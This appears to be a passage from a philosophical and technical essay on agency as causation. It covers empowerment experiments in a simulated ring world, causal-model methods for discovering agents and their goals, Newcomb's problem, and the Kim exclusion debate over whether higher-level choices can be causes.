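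A system that must repair at every step cannot move without leaving its kernel and giving up its guarantee of safety. All of its measured influence on position at noise levels above zero therefore comes from such moves. If only viable controls were counted, its empowerment would be 0 at those levels, so it can steer while remaining viable only when there is no noise.

### The versions side by side

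Finally, Tsiokos changes one feature of the ring world at a time and reports all three measures over two steps. A state now counts as safe if the budget is at least one unit, whether or not the system is damaged.

| Version | States in the kernel | Median empowerment (bits) | Idempotence defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64 | 1.661 | 0.333 |
| Phase has no effect on moves | 64 | 1.122 | 0.333 |
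| More noise | 64 | 1.153 | 0.333 |
| Repair sometimes fails | 64 | 1.557 | 0 |
| Skill added | 128 | 1.831 | 0.333 |
| No costs | 64 | 0.794 | 1 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Several of these numbers are hard to reconcile with the text or the earlier experiments, and the paper does not discuss any of the conflicts.

The most obvious problem is the defects in the table. Without repair, the defect is 0, the best possible score, but it was 1 in the repair experiment. The full system, which can repair perfectly, has a defect of 0.333, but it was 0 in the repair experiment. Its score also improves when repair sometimes fails. Different policies might explain these results, since the defect depends on the policy and Tsiokos doesn't say which one he used for the table. But then the table and the repair experiment would not be measuring the same thing. As they stand, the defects in the table do not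 support the claim that repair makes a system more object-like.

Removing repair also has a puzzling effect: it empties the kernel, even though safety here concerns only the budget. Repair may protect the budget indirectly, if a damaged system loses income, but the version with unreliable repair makes this unlikely. That version's kernel has 64 states, and under this explanation it should be empty. If repair can fail once, it can fail enough times in a row to exhaust the budget, and the strict definition counts even very improbable runs of failures.

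A better guess is that the system needs repair because it is an action the system has enough resources to keep taking, not because of its effect on damage. If moving uses more resources than the system gains and repairing does not, a system that can only move will eventually run out. The empty kernel would then have nothing to do with maintenance.

When costs are removed, median empowerment falls by more than half, from 1.661 to 0.794 bits. This is equally odd, because the system can still carry out every action sequence it could before, and possibly more. Adding inputs to a channel never lowers its capacity. The median could fall if the kernel now contained different states, but removing costs should only add states to the kernel, and its size is unchanged. Some other setting probably differs between the two versions. Tsiokos has published his code, so anyone can check the settings.

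The kernel sizes mean less than they seem to. Tsiokos writes that noise and weaker repair shrink the viable part of the system, but the kernel has 64 states in both versions, the same as in the full system, as expected from a definition that ignores the size of a risk. Adding skill doubles the kernel, probably because each old state now appears once for each of two skill levels. That would lengthen the list of states without making the system more durable.

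### Which separations the experiments establish

The first two versions in the table are the best evidence for treating persistence and difference-making as separate. They have the same kernel size and the same defect, but their empowerment differs by about half a bit. More noise has a similar effect. So a system's influence can change a good deal while both measures of its persistence stay the same, which the definitions did not guarantee.

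The experiments don't show the opposite case, in which persistence fails while actions still make a difference. To show it, Tsiokos would have to report the capacity of a system with an empty kernel. The version without repair has an empty kernel, but the convention sets its capacity to 0 bits. Its actual capacity over a few steps could be well above 0, as in the three-state example, and measuring it would show how quickly a failing system loses its influence.

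The experiments also don't show a system that persists without making any difference. The one-action system might be an example, but Tsiokos reports only its empowerment, not its kernel or defect.

These experiments do not appear to have been independently replicated or critiqued in print. Tsiokos still lists the paper as a working paper. He provides one command that reruns all the experiments and another that audits the output. The audit checks that the files are complete, that each result matches its recorded settings and that the stored probabilities are valid. It does not check whether the results support the paper's claims about them, so it would not catch a claim that two distributions "coincide" when the distance between them is 0.096.

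## Finding agents by intervening on a causal model

The measurements in the ring world required knowing in advance which variables were actions. Kenton and colleagues describe a series of experiments that would, under certain assumptions, show which variables are decisions and what those decisions are for.

The causal definition of an agent starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons. If an agent acts because it expects a certain result, it should act differently once it learns that the action no longer has that result. An agent is therefore defined as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Testing for this requires intervening on how the system's actions influence the world.

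### A mouse on ice

A *structural causal model* gives each variable an equation that determines its value from other variables and random noise. An arrow from one variable to another means the first appears in the second's equation.

In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row, with cheese in one of the outer two. The mouse chooses a direction, $D$. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position, $X$, matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The variable $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows run $D \to X \to U$.

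Three dominoes in a row have the same graph as the mouse, and pushing the first affects the last. To distinguish the mouse from the dominoes, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which represents the rule that determines the variable's value. In the mouse example, $\tilde{X}$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy.

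Researchers who build causal models often assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, the physical law that makes air colder at higher altitudes is the same in flat and mountainous countries. The dominoes fit this assumption, since gluing the last one to the table does not change how the first one falls. The mouse violates it, because moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy.

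Intervening on $X$ means putting the mouse in a particular square on one occasion, after its policy is settled. Intervening on $\tilde{X}$ means changing the ice and letting the mouse learn about the change. One way to do this is to put the mouse in the same grid many times with the new ice, and record its policy once its behaviour stops changing. The mouse needs the chance to learn because even a person would fail the test if nobody told her what had changed.

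### Drawing the arrows

To test whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter intervenes to fix all the remaining variables, varies the first, and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. If they change for at least one setting of the remaining variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. Kenton and colleagues call this *leave-one-out* causal discovery and apply it to every ordered pair of variables.

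The mouse model has six variables, counting mechanisms, and so 30 possible arrows. Seven of them turn out to be real. Two are the original arrows, three run from each mechanism to its own variable, and two run between mechanisms, $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$ and $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$. The arrows between mechanisms come from experiments like these, in which the chance of getting the cheese after choosing right is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$:

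| Chance that position matches choice, $p$ | Chance that cheese is on the right, $q$ | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

The first two rows differ only in the ice, and the best choice changes, so there is an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. The first and third rows differ only in the cheese, and the best choice changes again, so there is also an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$.

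The work this method requires grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables form 380 ordered pairs, and each pair has 262,144 possible settings of the other variables, for a total of about 100 million combinations. Kenton and colleagues point out that faster methods exist, though they usually require extra assumptions.

### Telling the goal from the means

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. Further experiments on the arrows between mechanisms bring this out. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$ *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

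- $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ when $W$ no longer affects anything else, which suggests that $W$ matters for its own sake.
- $\tilde{V}$ stops responding to $\tilde{W}$ when $V$ no longer affects anything else, which suggests that $V$ responds for the sake of its effects.

The arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut off and the mouse keeps responding. But if the ice is so slippery that the mouse ends up on either side with equal probability, as in the fourth row, its choice makes no difference, and moving the cheese no longer changes its policy.

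The arrow from the ice to the policy is not terminal. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, as in the last row, the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of eating, so the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

The final step turns these labels into a *game graph*, a diagram of who decides what and why. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility (something an agent wants for its own sake) if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. So $D$ is a decision, $U$ is its utility, and $X$ is a chance variable between them.

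The second condition also excludes things that change with their surroundings for no purpose. A wooden door swells in a damp climate, so the same push moves it less, but it would swell just as much if opening it had no effect on anything.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to systems that recommend online content. Some researchers had proposed that such a system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But if the model was trained on past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, and an ordinary causal graph does not show this adaptation.

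### Thermostats and their makers

The same steps show why whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the model includes its designers. Let $S$ be whether the thermostat switches the heater on and $T$ the later temperature of the room. Then $\tilde{S}$ is the switching rule, and $\tilde{T}$ is how the room responds to the switch. Suppose an experimenter replaces the heater with a cooler. An installed thermostat keeps its old rule, so there is no arrow from $\tilde{T}$ to $\tilde{S}$ and the model contains no agent.

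If the experimenter makes the same change before the thermostat is designed and tells the designers, they choose a different rule, so the arrow appears. The arrow is terminal because temperature has no further effects in this model and the designers would have no reason to change the rule if the switch did nothing. $S$ is now a decision and $T$ its utility.

Kenton and colleagues give a related example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision made for the sake of correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. They consider this reasonable, since somebody did decide to produce that thermometer. But a variable can then be a "decision" even if the object it describes decides nothing, and the result depends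 on which variables the modeller includes.

They conclude something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. By their definition, a trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

It is not always clear whether a system has adopted a new policy or is applying its old policy to new inputs. One example is a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from the payouts. Kenton and colleagues show that if the modeller leaves the earlier rounds out of the graph, their influence appears as an arrow from the payout mechanism to the program's policy. The program then counts as an agent. But if the modeller treats the record of payouts as an input to one unchanging rule, the arrow disappears.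 The same problem arises for a trained network whose weights are fixed but whose input includes a record of its earlier attempts.

### Influence without adaptation

The installed thermostat still has influence. If the heater is powerful enough, switching it on or off determines whether the room is warm or cold, which gives up to 1 bit of empowerment. A mouse that habitually goes right, whatever happens, has as much empowerment as one that adapts. On the original ice, the choice of direction can carry about 0.19 bits of information on the final position in both cases.

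Empowerment is also 0.19 bits when the mouse slips the opposite way three times out of four, because a signal that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is right equally often. But this change makes the adaptable mouse reverse its policy. Measuring empowerment involves intervening on the mouse's action and observing the world, whereas Kenton and colleagues intervene on how the world responds and observe the mouse's policy.

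Something can also pass their test without having any current influence. If the ice leaves the mouse's position entirely to chance, the mouse has no empowerment over where it ends up, but it still counts as an agent because it would respond if the ice became less slippery. Likewise, a paralysed person would presumably change what she tried to do if her limbs began to work again, so this definition can count her as an agent, while Tsiokos's cannot.

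The definition therefore belongs with the accounts that treat agency as causation within one level, but it requires a system to respond to the difference its actions make as well as to make one. The test is also somewhat relevant to what makes action possible, because mechanism variables describe lasting features of a system, close to what some philosophers call structuring causes.

But the model leaves out the mouse's metabolism, so the method would identify the mouse as an agent whether or not it needed to eat. The method also leaves the choice of variables to the experimenter, who must already know how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. Kenton and colleagues offer only advice on making that choice.

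### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the correct game graph if the system meets five assumptions:

- Each agent has a decision that affects one of its own utilities, and the links between decisions and the utilities they serve never join two agents together.
- Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, including the ones the experimenter creates.
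- When several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes by any deterministic rule.

A second procedure turns a game graph back into a graph with mechanisms. With one further restriction, each procedure reverses the other, so the two graphs are equivalent descriptions of the same system, one in terms of causes and the other in terms of choices.

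The procedure identifies decisions by their terminal arrows, and the fourth assumption is that only decisions have such arrows. Because the theorem relies on this assumption, it shows that the procedure will find agents of this kind, but not that everything with a terminal arrow should count as an agent. Someone who doubts that a thermostat and its factory together form an agent can reject the assumption.

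The second assumption is demanding because real animals and programs do not always make the best choice. The procedure can detect decisions under weaker conditions, as long as the policy responds to the changes, but it may then give false positives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists similar conditions under which behavioural experiments could identify an agent's goal, including optimal choice and perfect generalisation to new environments, and describes them as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

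Kenton and colleagues show what happens when the first assumption fails. If a person and a robot assistant share the same utility, the procedure treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent. For example, diners may choose a restaurant by its reputation. Tonight's cooking affects how much they enjoy their meal but not tonight's income, because they have already chosen to come. The restaurant's policy does affect its income, through its reputation with diners. In a system with this structure, the procedure labels the cooking as chance.

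### Setting the act or setting the policy

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, has a similar gap between act and policy. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

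*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the problem with a decision $D$, a prediction $P$ and the money $U$. $D$ and $P$ both affect $U$ but not each other. They are correlated because the predictor's mechanism $\tilde{P}$ responds to your policy $\tilde{D}$.

An intervention on $D$ cuts the act off from the policy that would normally produce it, so the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. Causal decision theory evaluates acts this way, so it recommends taking both.

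An intervention on $\tilde{D}$ changes both the prediction and the act. A policy of taking one box is worth $990,000 on average, since the million is there 99 percent of the time, while a policy of taking both is worth $11,000. Functional decision theory, which evaluates policies, therefore recommends taking one box.

Your act makes no difference to whether the million is in the box, so the channel from your act to the contents of the box has a capacity of 0 bits. The channel from your policy to the contents has a capacity of about 0.92 bits. Any account of agency as difference-making therefore has to specify what is being set. The theorem's best-choice assumption ignores this kind of influence from a policy, because each agent chooses its policy as if the other mechanisms were fixed. That is why the procedure misses the restaurant.

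The recommendations also differ if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. Once you see the million, taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more. But people whose policy is to leave the $1,000 in that situation nearly always find the million there.

Even "setting the policy" can be ambiguous. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against a program with the same source code as yours. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Defecting is best if an intervention changes only your copy of the policy, but cooperating is best if it changes what the shared code does everywhere, because your opponent's choice then changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of intervention "logical" and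 acknowledge that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to discover its effects by experiment.

### Inferring agents from behaviour alone

Interventions are often impossible, for example when only a recording of the system survives. The method in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) needs only a record of what a system observed and did. It compares the explanation that the system is a *device*, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, with the explanation that it is an *agent*, which has a goal and mostly chooses the best action for reaching it. The method gives the two explanations equal probability at the start and updates with Bayes' rule, which favours whichever made the observed behaviour more likely.

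They test this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible device reacts to the triangle's last move and whatever is in front of it, and each possible agent wants to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation is favoured by more than 100 million to one. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation is favoured by about 940 to one. The agent explanation is also favoured when the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because a simple device would be very unlikely to get there at all.

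The results depend on which explanations are available. In one run, the triangle seems to change its goal partway through. The agent explanation wins easily if agents can switch goals, but the device explanation wins if each agent must keep a single goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. They say their probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

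Kenton and colleagues object that the method is based only on what the system actually does, so it may mistake a lucky system for an agent. Their example, a rock that happens to fit the pipe it blocks, may be a weak one, because "it stays where it is" is as simple as any explanation in terms of goals. A better example is a sleepwalker who happens to take the shortest way out of a building. One walk might look purposeful, but moving the exit would show that it wasn't. They also argue that when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too simple to be described more briefly by a goal, whereas an experiment can still show whether the choice would change.

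The two approaches also disagree about a trained network in the program AlphaGo that could play Go well without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues consider it a strong candidate for a goal-based description, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of its weights. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a frozen network like this generally isn't an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if the rules changed so that the usual winner lost. Each approach captures something people mean by having a goal, either that the goal best explains something's current behaviour or that it would behave differently if that behaviour stopped achieving the goal.

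### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, combine the two approaches. They criticise *Discovering Agents* for requiring the modeller to label mechanisms by hand and for giving only a yes-or-no answer. They instead measure how much better than chance one can predict a variable's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising some utility. A mouse that can tell where the cheese is and always goes towards it gets the maximum score for a two-way choice, and one that goes towards it 80 percent of the time gets a little over a quarter of that. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the maximum, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

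They prove that a system always scores zero for a utility it cannot affect. So their measure, like the definition in *Discovering Agents*, treats difference-making as necessary but not sufficient for agency. Unlike that definition, it doesn't require the experimenter to change the mechanisms and see whether the policy adapts.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. A mouse that goes for the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry, and the list of possible goals has no obvious end. They also describe a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour. They conclude that the score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

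Interventions on mechanisms partly answer these objections. An experimenter could replace the cheese with other food, or remove the black hole, and see whether the mouse's policy changed. But each new distinction requires another variable, and someone has to decide when to stop adding them. So the results can be objective for a chosen set of variables without showing that the set is the right one.

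### Agents made of agents

*Discovering Agents* applies its procedure to a common type of learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The procedure finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high rating from the critic and a critic whose goal is accurate prediction. Neither has reward as its goal, yet the whole program seems to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a coarser graph with a single reward-seeking agent is also accurate, but they do not prove it.

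In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove this using two maps from a detailed model to a coarse one. One maps values and the other maps interventions. The coarse model is a valid *abstraction* if it correctly predicts the coarse result of every detailed intervention that the second map covers. They show that the coarse model of the actor and critic meets this condition, and that its single agent maximises reward. One program can therefore be two agents at one level and one agent at another.

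They also have to exclude trivial agents. If utility is the same for every outcome, any behaviour is optimal, so even a rock counts as an optimiser. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two situations.

One of their results limits what can become an agent through redescription alone. A candidate cannot be a non-trivial agent at the higher level if none of the mechanisms that make it up ever respond to anything, every coarse intervention corresponds to a detailed one, and the coarse description keeps every difference among the candidate's inputs. An awning that closes automatically in heavy rain but not in drizzle shows why the condition about inputs matters. If the coarse description recorded only "rain" and the climate changed from drizzle to downpours, the awning would seem to have changed its policy, although its mechanism had stayed the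 same.

Jørgensen and colleagues then simulate five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much to pollute. They change the citizens' preferences and test whether a model that treats each country as one agent can predict the new pollution levels. When the median vote decides, the model's error is 89 percent lower than that of a baseline that assumes nothing changes. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, its error is 9 percent higher than the baseline's. They use such results to assess how far each voting system turns a country into a collective agent, but the comparison also reflects how random the outcome is. The baseline's error is almost four times as large under the random system as under the median vote, and randomness alone could make a country hard to predict.

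Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject this whole approach. They group *Discovering Agents* with accounts that model agents from the outside, and object that predicting what a system does is different from explaining what starts an action. The objection is only partly fair, because the method uses experiments as well as prediction. The experiments show that the mouse's policy responds to consequences, but not what inside the mouse produces the response.

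Ohmura and colleagues argue that no account confined to one level can explain how an action begins. One can trace a movement back from the muscles to the motor cortex and beyond without finding a point where the agent starts it. They propose that higher-level states, such as beliefs and desires, follow their own laws and cause changes at the lower level. Kim's exclusion argument is an objection to this kind of causation.

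## Whether a higher-level agent can cause anything

A woman chooses to throw a stone, her arm swings, and the stone splashes into a pond. If agency is causation at her level of description, her choice must be one of the causes of the splash. Jaegwon Kim argued that it can't be one unless the choice is a physical state of her brain.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim directed the argument at *non-reductive physicalism*, the view that mental states supervene on physical states and cause things, but are not identical to physical states. List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, sketch a short version of it. Applied to the thrower, it has four premises:

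1. *Supervenience.* Her choice could not have been different unless something in her brain had been different.
2. *Distinctness.* Her choice is not identical to the brain state that realises it (the state in which the choice consists on this occasion), because a different pattern of firing neurons could have realised the same choice.
3. *Closure.* The swing of her arm is a physical event with a cause, so it has a sufficient physical cause. Presumably this is the brain state.
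4. *Exclusion.* If the brain state is sufficient for the swing, nothing distinct that supervenes on the brain state also causes the swing.

It follows that her choice did not cause her arm to swing. Since the choice could affect the stone only through her arm, it did not cause the splash either.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives a more general version, in which no event has more than one sufficient cause. A firing squad in which two members each fire a fatal bullet seems to be a counterexample. Kim's version allows for such cases, but he thought it implausible that every human action was one of them. The two bullets also travel separately, and either could have arrived without the other, whereas the choice and the brain state have no separate routes to the arm. Kim insists that "there is only one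 causal process here" (quoted in Baumgartner 2009, *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*).

The argument applies to more than minds. One could use it to show that a stone's hardness never breaks a window, since the arrangement of the stone's molecules is enough to break it. The argument also counts against causal models like the one of the mouse on ice, in which an arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position.

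Kim took it for granted that there are mental causes, so he gave up the second premise rather than conclude that choices do nothing, as *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains. On this view, the thrower's choice causes the splash because it is a physical state. Someone who thinks of agency as causation could accept this, but choices in people, octopuses and firms would have little in common physically, so it would be harder to give one account of them all.

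### The pigeon and the scarlet chip

List and Menzies reject the fourth premise, because being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to get pregnant, but the pill is not the reason, since he wouldn't have got pregnant without it. On their account a cause has to make a difference. The presence of $F$ makes a difference to the presence of $G$ if two conditions hold:

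- $G$ is present in all the closest possible situations in which $F$ is present.
- $G$ is absent in all the closest possible situations in which $F$ is absent.

The closest situations are those most like the actual one in the respects that matter.

Their main example comes from a 1992 paper by Stephen Yablo. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks it. If the chip had not been red, she would not have pecked, so its redness made a difference. If it had not been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and she would still have pecked. The exact shade therefore fails the second condition, even though it was sufficient for the peck and the redness supervenes on it. This is a counterexample to Kim's exclusion principle, which implies that only the shade caused the peck.

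Yablo called the redness more *proportional* to the effect. According to *Proportionality* (2021), citing the scarlet colour is too specific because it leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at other reds too.

The thrower's choice is like the redness, and the exact pattern of firing in her brain is like the shade. If that pattern had not occurred, another would probably have realised the same choice, and her arm would still have swung. If she had not chosen to throw, her arm would not have swung. So the choice, rather than the exact pattern, caused the swing.

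List and Menzies support this with research on monkeys at Caltech. Richard Andersen and his colleagues recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach. A program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The signals were average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. List and Menzies infer that the monkey's intention caused the reach, and that the particular sequence of firing did not.

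The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. It shows that the averages carry information about the reach, but the experimenters did not replace one sequence with another of the same average to see whether the monkey still reached. An average firing rate is also a physical property of the brain, so Kim could accept that the exact sequence is too specific to be the cause and propose the average instead. If every intention goes with one distinctive pattern of averages, the intention and the pattern make exactly the same difference, and he could say they are the same thing. List and Menzies allow that some mental properties may be identical to physical ones.

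### When the exact state makes the difference

Sometimes the lower-level property counts as the cause. Suppose Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet. Showing her something red would then not be enough to make her peck, so redness would fail the first condition, while scarlet would meet both.

The result also depends on what else might have happened. Suppose the chip comes from a box, and the closest situations are those in which the experimenter draws some chip from that box:

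| What Sophie pecks at | Chips in the box | Does redness make a difference? | Does scarlet make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any red | Scarlet, other reds, blue | Yes | No |
| Only scarlet | Scarlet, other reds, blue | No | Yes |
| Any red | Scarlet, blue | Yes | Yes |
| Only scarlet | Scarlet, blue | Yes | Yes |

In the last two rows, a chip that is not scarlet has to be blue, so both properties make a difference. List and Menzies prove more generally that if the higher-level property makes a difference, the lower-level one does too, unless the effect would still occur in some of the closest situations where the higher-level property has a different realiser. When the effect would still occur, they call the causal relation *realization-insensitive*, and the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of what Kim argued.

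Which level makes the difference can therefore depend on the effect. The thrower's choice makes the difference to whether the stone ends up in the pond, but the exact timing of her neurons may make the difference to whether it lies ten centimetres left of the middle, because the same choice with slightly different timing would have put it somewhere else.

The same reasoning can imply that an agent's decision did not cause an outcome. Suppose a clerk raises a price, but a colleague would have raised it if she had not, because company policy required it. The policy then makes a difference to the price, but her decision doesn't. Someone who thinks she still caused the increase needs a different account of causation, or has to ignore the colleague when deciding which situations are closest.

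List and Menzies give no general rule for deciding which situations are closest. They say the answer varies with context, and that researchers in sciences above physics usually expect causal relations to hold however the higher-level property is realised. So whether the higher-level property, rather than the lower-level one, is the cause depends partly on what scientists choose to count as a causal relation. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that their account of closeness has an unexplained free parameter and often counts too many properties as causes.

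McDonnell (2016) goes further and calls the demand for proportionality a bug. One of List and Menzies' examples shows why the demand can seem too strict. A drug cures a disease at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers. On their account, the cause was a dose of at least 150 milligrams, not a dose of exactly 150 milligrams, because 200 would also have worked. But it is odd to deny that the dose the patient took cured him.

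Kim replied differently, saying that he meant causation as *production*, in which the cause generates the effect, and that this is stronger than dependence. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly enough to settle the matter. A physical account of production, perhaps in terms of energy passing from one thing to another, might favour the neurons as the cause. But it would fit agency badly, because people are also responsible for omissions. Someone who chooses not to warn a friend about thin ice passes no energy to the friend, yet the choice may be why the friend falls in.

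Kim also claimed that his argument relied on an intuitive understanding of causation. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* reports three experiments that tested whether laypeople share it. Participants were willing to call both a higher-level property and its realisers causes, and were not troubled by the resulting overdetermination. These findings don't settle what causation is, but they weaken Kim's appeal to intuition. They also fit poorly with List and Menzies' claim that a higher-level cause can exclude the state that realises it.

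### Changing the choice while holding the brain fixed

Baumgartner argues that the theory of causation in James Woodward's 2003 book rules out higher-level causes. The theory seems well suited to defending them, because it defines causes by what happens under interventions.

On Woodward's original theory, $X$ is a cause of $Y$ only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or its probability, while the variables on other routes to $Y$ stay fixed. The intervention must itself meet four conditions:

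- It causes a change in $X$.
- It overrides the other causes of $X$.
- It affects $Y$ only through $X$.
- It is statistically independent of every cause of $Y$ that acts by a route that bypasses $X$.

Let $X$ be the thrower's choice and $Y$ the swing of her arm. Her brain state is also a cause of the swing, and it acts by a route that bypasses her choice, because the choice supervenes on the brain state and supervenience is not a causal relation. An intervention on her choice must therefore change the choice without any correlated change in her brain state. Supervenience rules this out, since her choice cannot change unless her brain state does, so no intervention on her choice is possible and her choice does not cause the swing.

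This argument rests on weaker assumptions than Kim's. The brain state has to be a cause of the swing but needn't be a sufficient one, and Baumgartner doesn't have to assume that overdetermination is rare. He describes a neuron that makes two others fire, either of which is enough to make a fourth fire. An experimenter could silence one of the middle neurons and switch the other on and off, so Woodward's theory counts both as causes, even though they normally overdetermine the result. No experimenter could do the same with a choice and the brain state that realises it.

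Kenton and colleagues leave the mouse's brain out of their model. Their procedure, too, requires an experimenter to set each variable while fixing all the others, so it would break down if the model included both the mouse's choice and the brain state that realises it. But leaving out the brain state doesn't answer Baumgartner, because Woodward's conditions on interventions cover every cause of $Y$, whether or not the modeller includes it.

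The conditions cannot safely apply only to the variables in the model. Suppose a gardener always turns on the radio when he starts watering. If the model included only his hand on the switch, the radio and the wet lawn, using the switch would look like an intervention on the radio, and the radio would seem to make the lawn wet. Baumgartner's later paper, *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, uses a similar structure to show this.

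### Woodward's amended definition

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, responds that exclusion arguments depend on holding the wrong things fixed. As Baumgartner reconstructs Woodward's revised definition of an intervention, an intervention on $X$ may affect $Y$ through $X$ or through the physical basis of $X$, but it must still be independent of all other causes of $Y$. An experimenter testing whether $X$ causes $Y$ no longer has to hold the physical basis of $X$ or $Y$ fixed.

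Persuading the thrower not to throw can then count as an intervention on her choice, although it also changes her brain. If her arm stays at her side as a result, her choice is a cause of what her arm does.

Woodward defends the change by pointing to cases that nobody finds puzzling. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which prevents it. No one can change the total while holding both parts fixed, but that is no reason to conclude that the total has no effects. Similarly, a researcher testing a drug does not try to change whether patients take it while holding the chemicals in their bodies fixed.

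Baumgartner replies that these cases differ from the one in dispute. Total cholesterol is just the two kinds together, so it has no separate influence to confuse with theirs. The medical researcher likewise assumes that the drug works through its chemistry. But a non-reductive physicalist says that a choice is something more than the brain state. If the two are distinct, an experimenter who changes both at once seems unable to tell which one moved the arm.

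(The cholesterol example also shows that a coarse variable can be a poor cause. Raising the total by one unit is harmful if the extra is low-density and protective if it is high-density. Choices may be better causes than this, but that depends on how little their realisation matters.)

Baumgartner mainly objects that the amendment assumes what the non-reductive physicalist wanted to show. He compares two causal structures. In both, a decision supervenes on activity in the frontal lobe, which sends a signal to the motor cortex, which moves the arm. In one, the decision also helps to cause the signal, while in the other it is an *epiphenomenon*, which accompanies the physical process without affecting anything. The structures would behave differently only if someone changed the decision while holding the frontal activity fixed, which is impossible. No possible experiment could therefore distinguish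 them, yet under the amended theory the decision always counts as a cause.

Woodward answers that the two diagrams represent the same causal structure, because no possible intervention could tell them apart. Baumgartner points out that the extra arrow is then only a convention, and that one could equally adopt a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible.

The complaint succeeds against anyone who hoped to refute epiphenomenalism by experiment. It is less damaging to Woodward, whose main aim was to make higher-level causes compatible with his theory. Defenders of exclusion can't produce a deciding experiment either. The two sides agree about whether persuading the thrower would keep the pond calm, but they still disagree about whether causation involves more than such facts.

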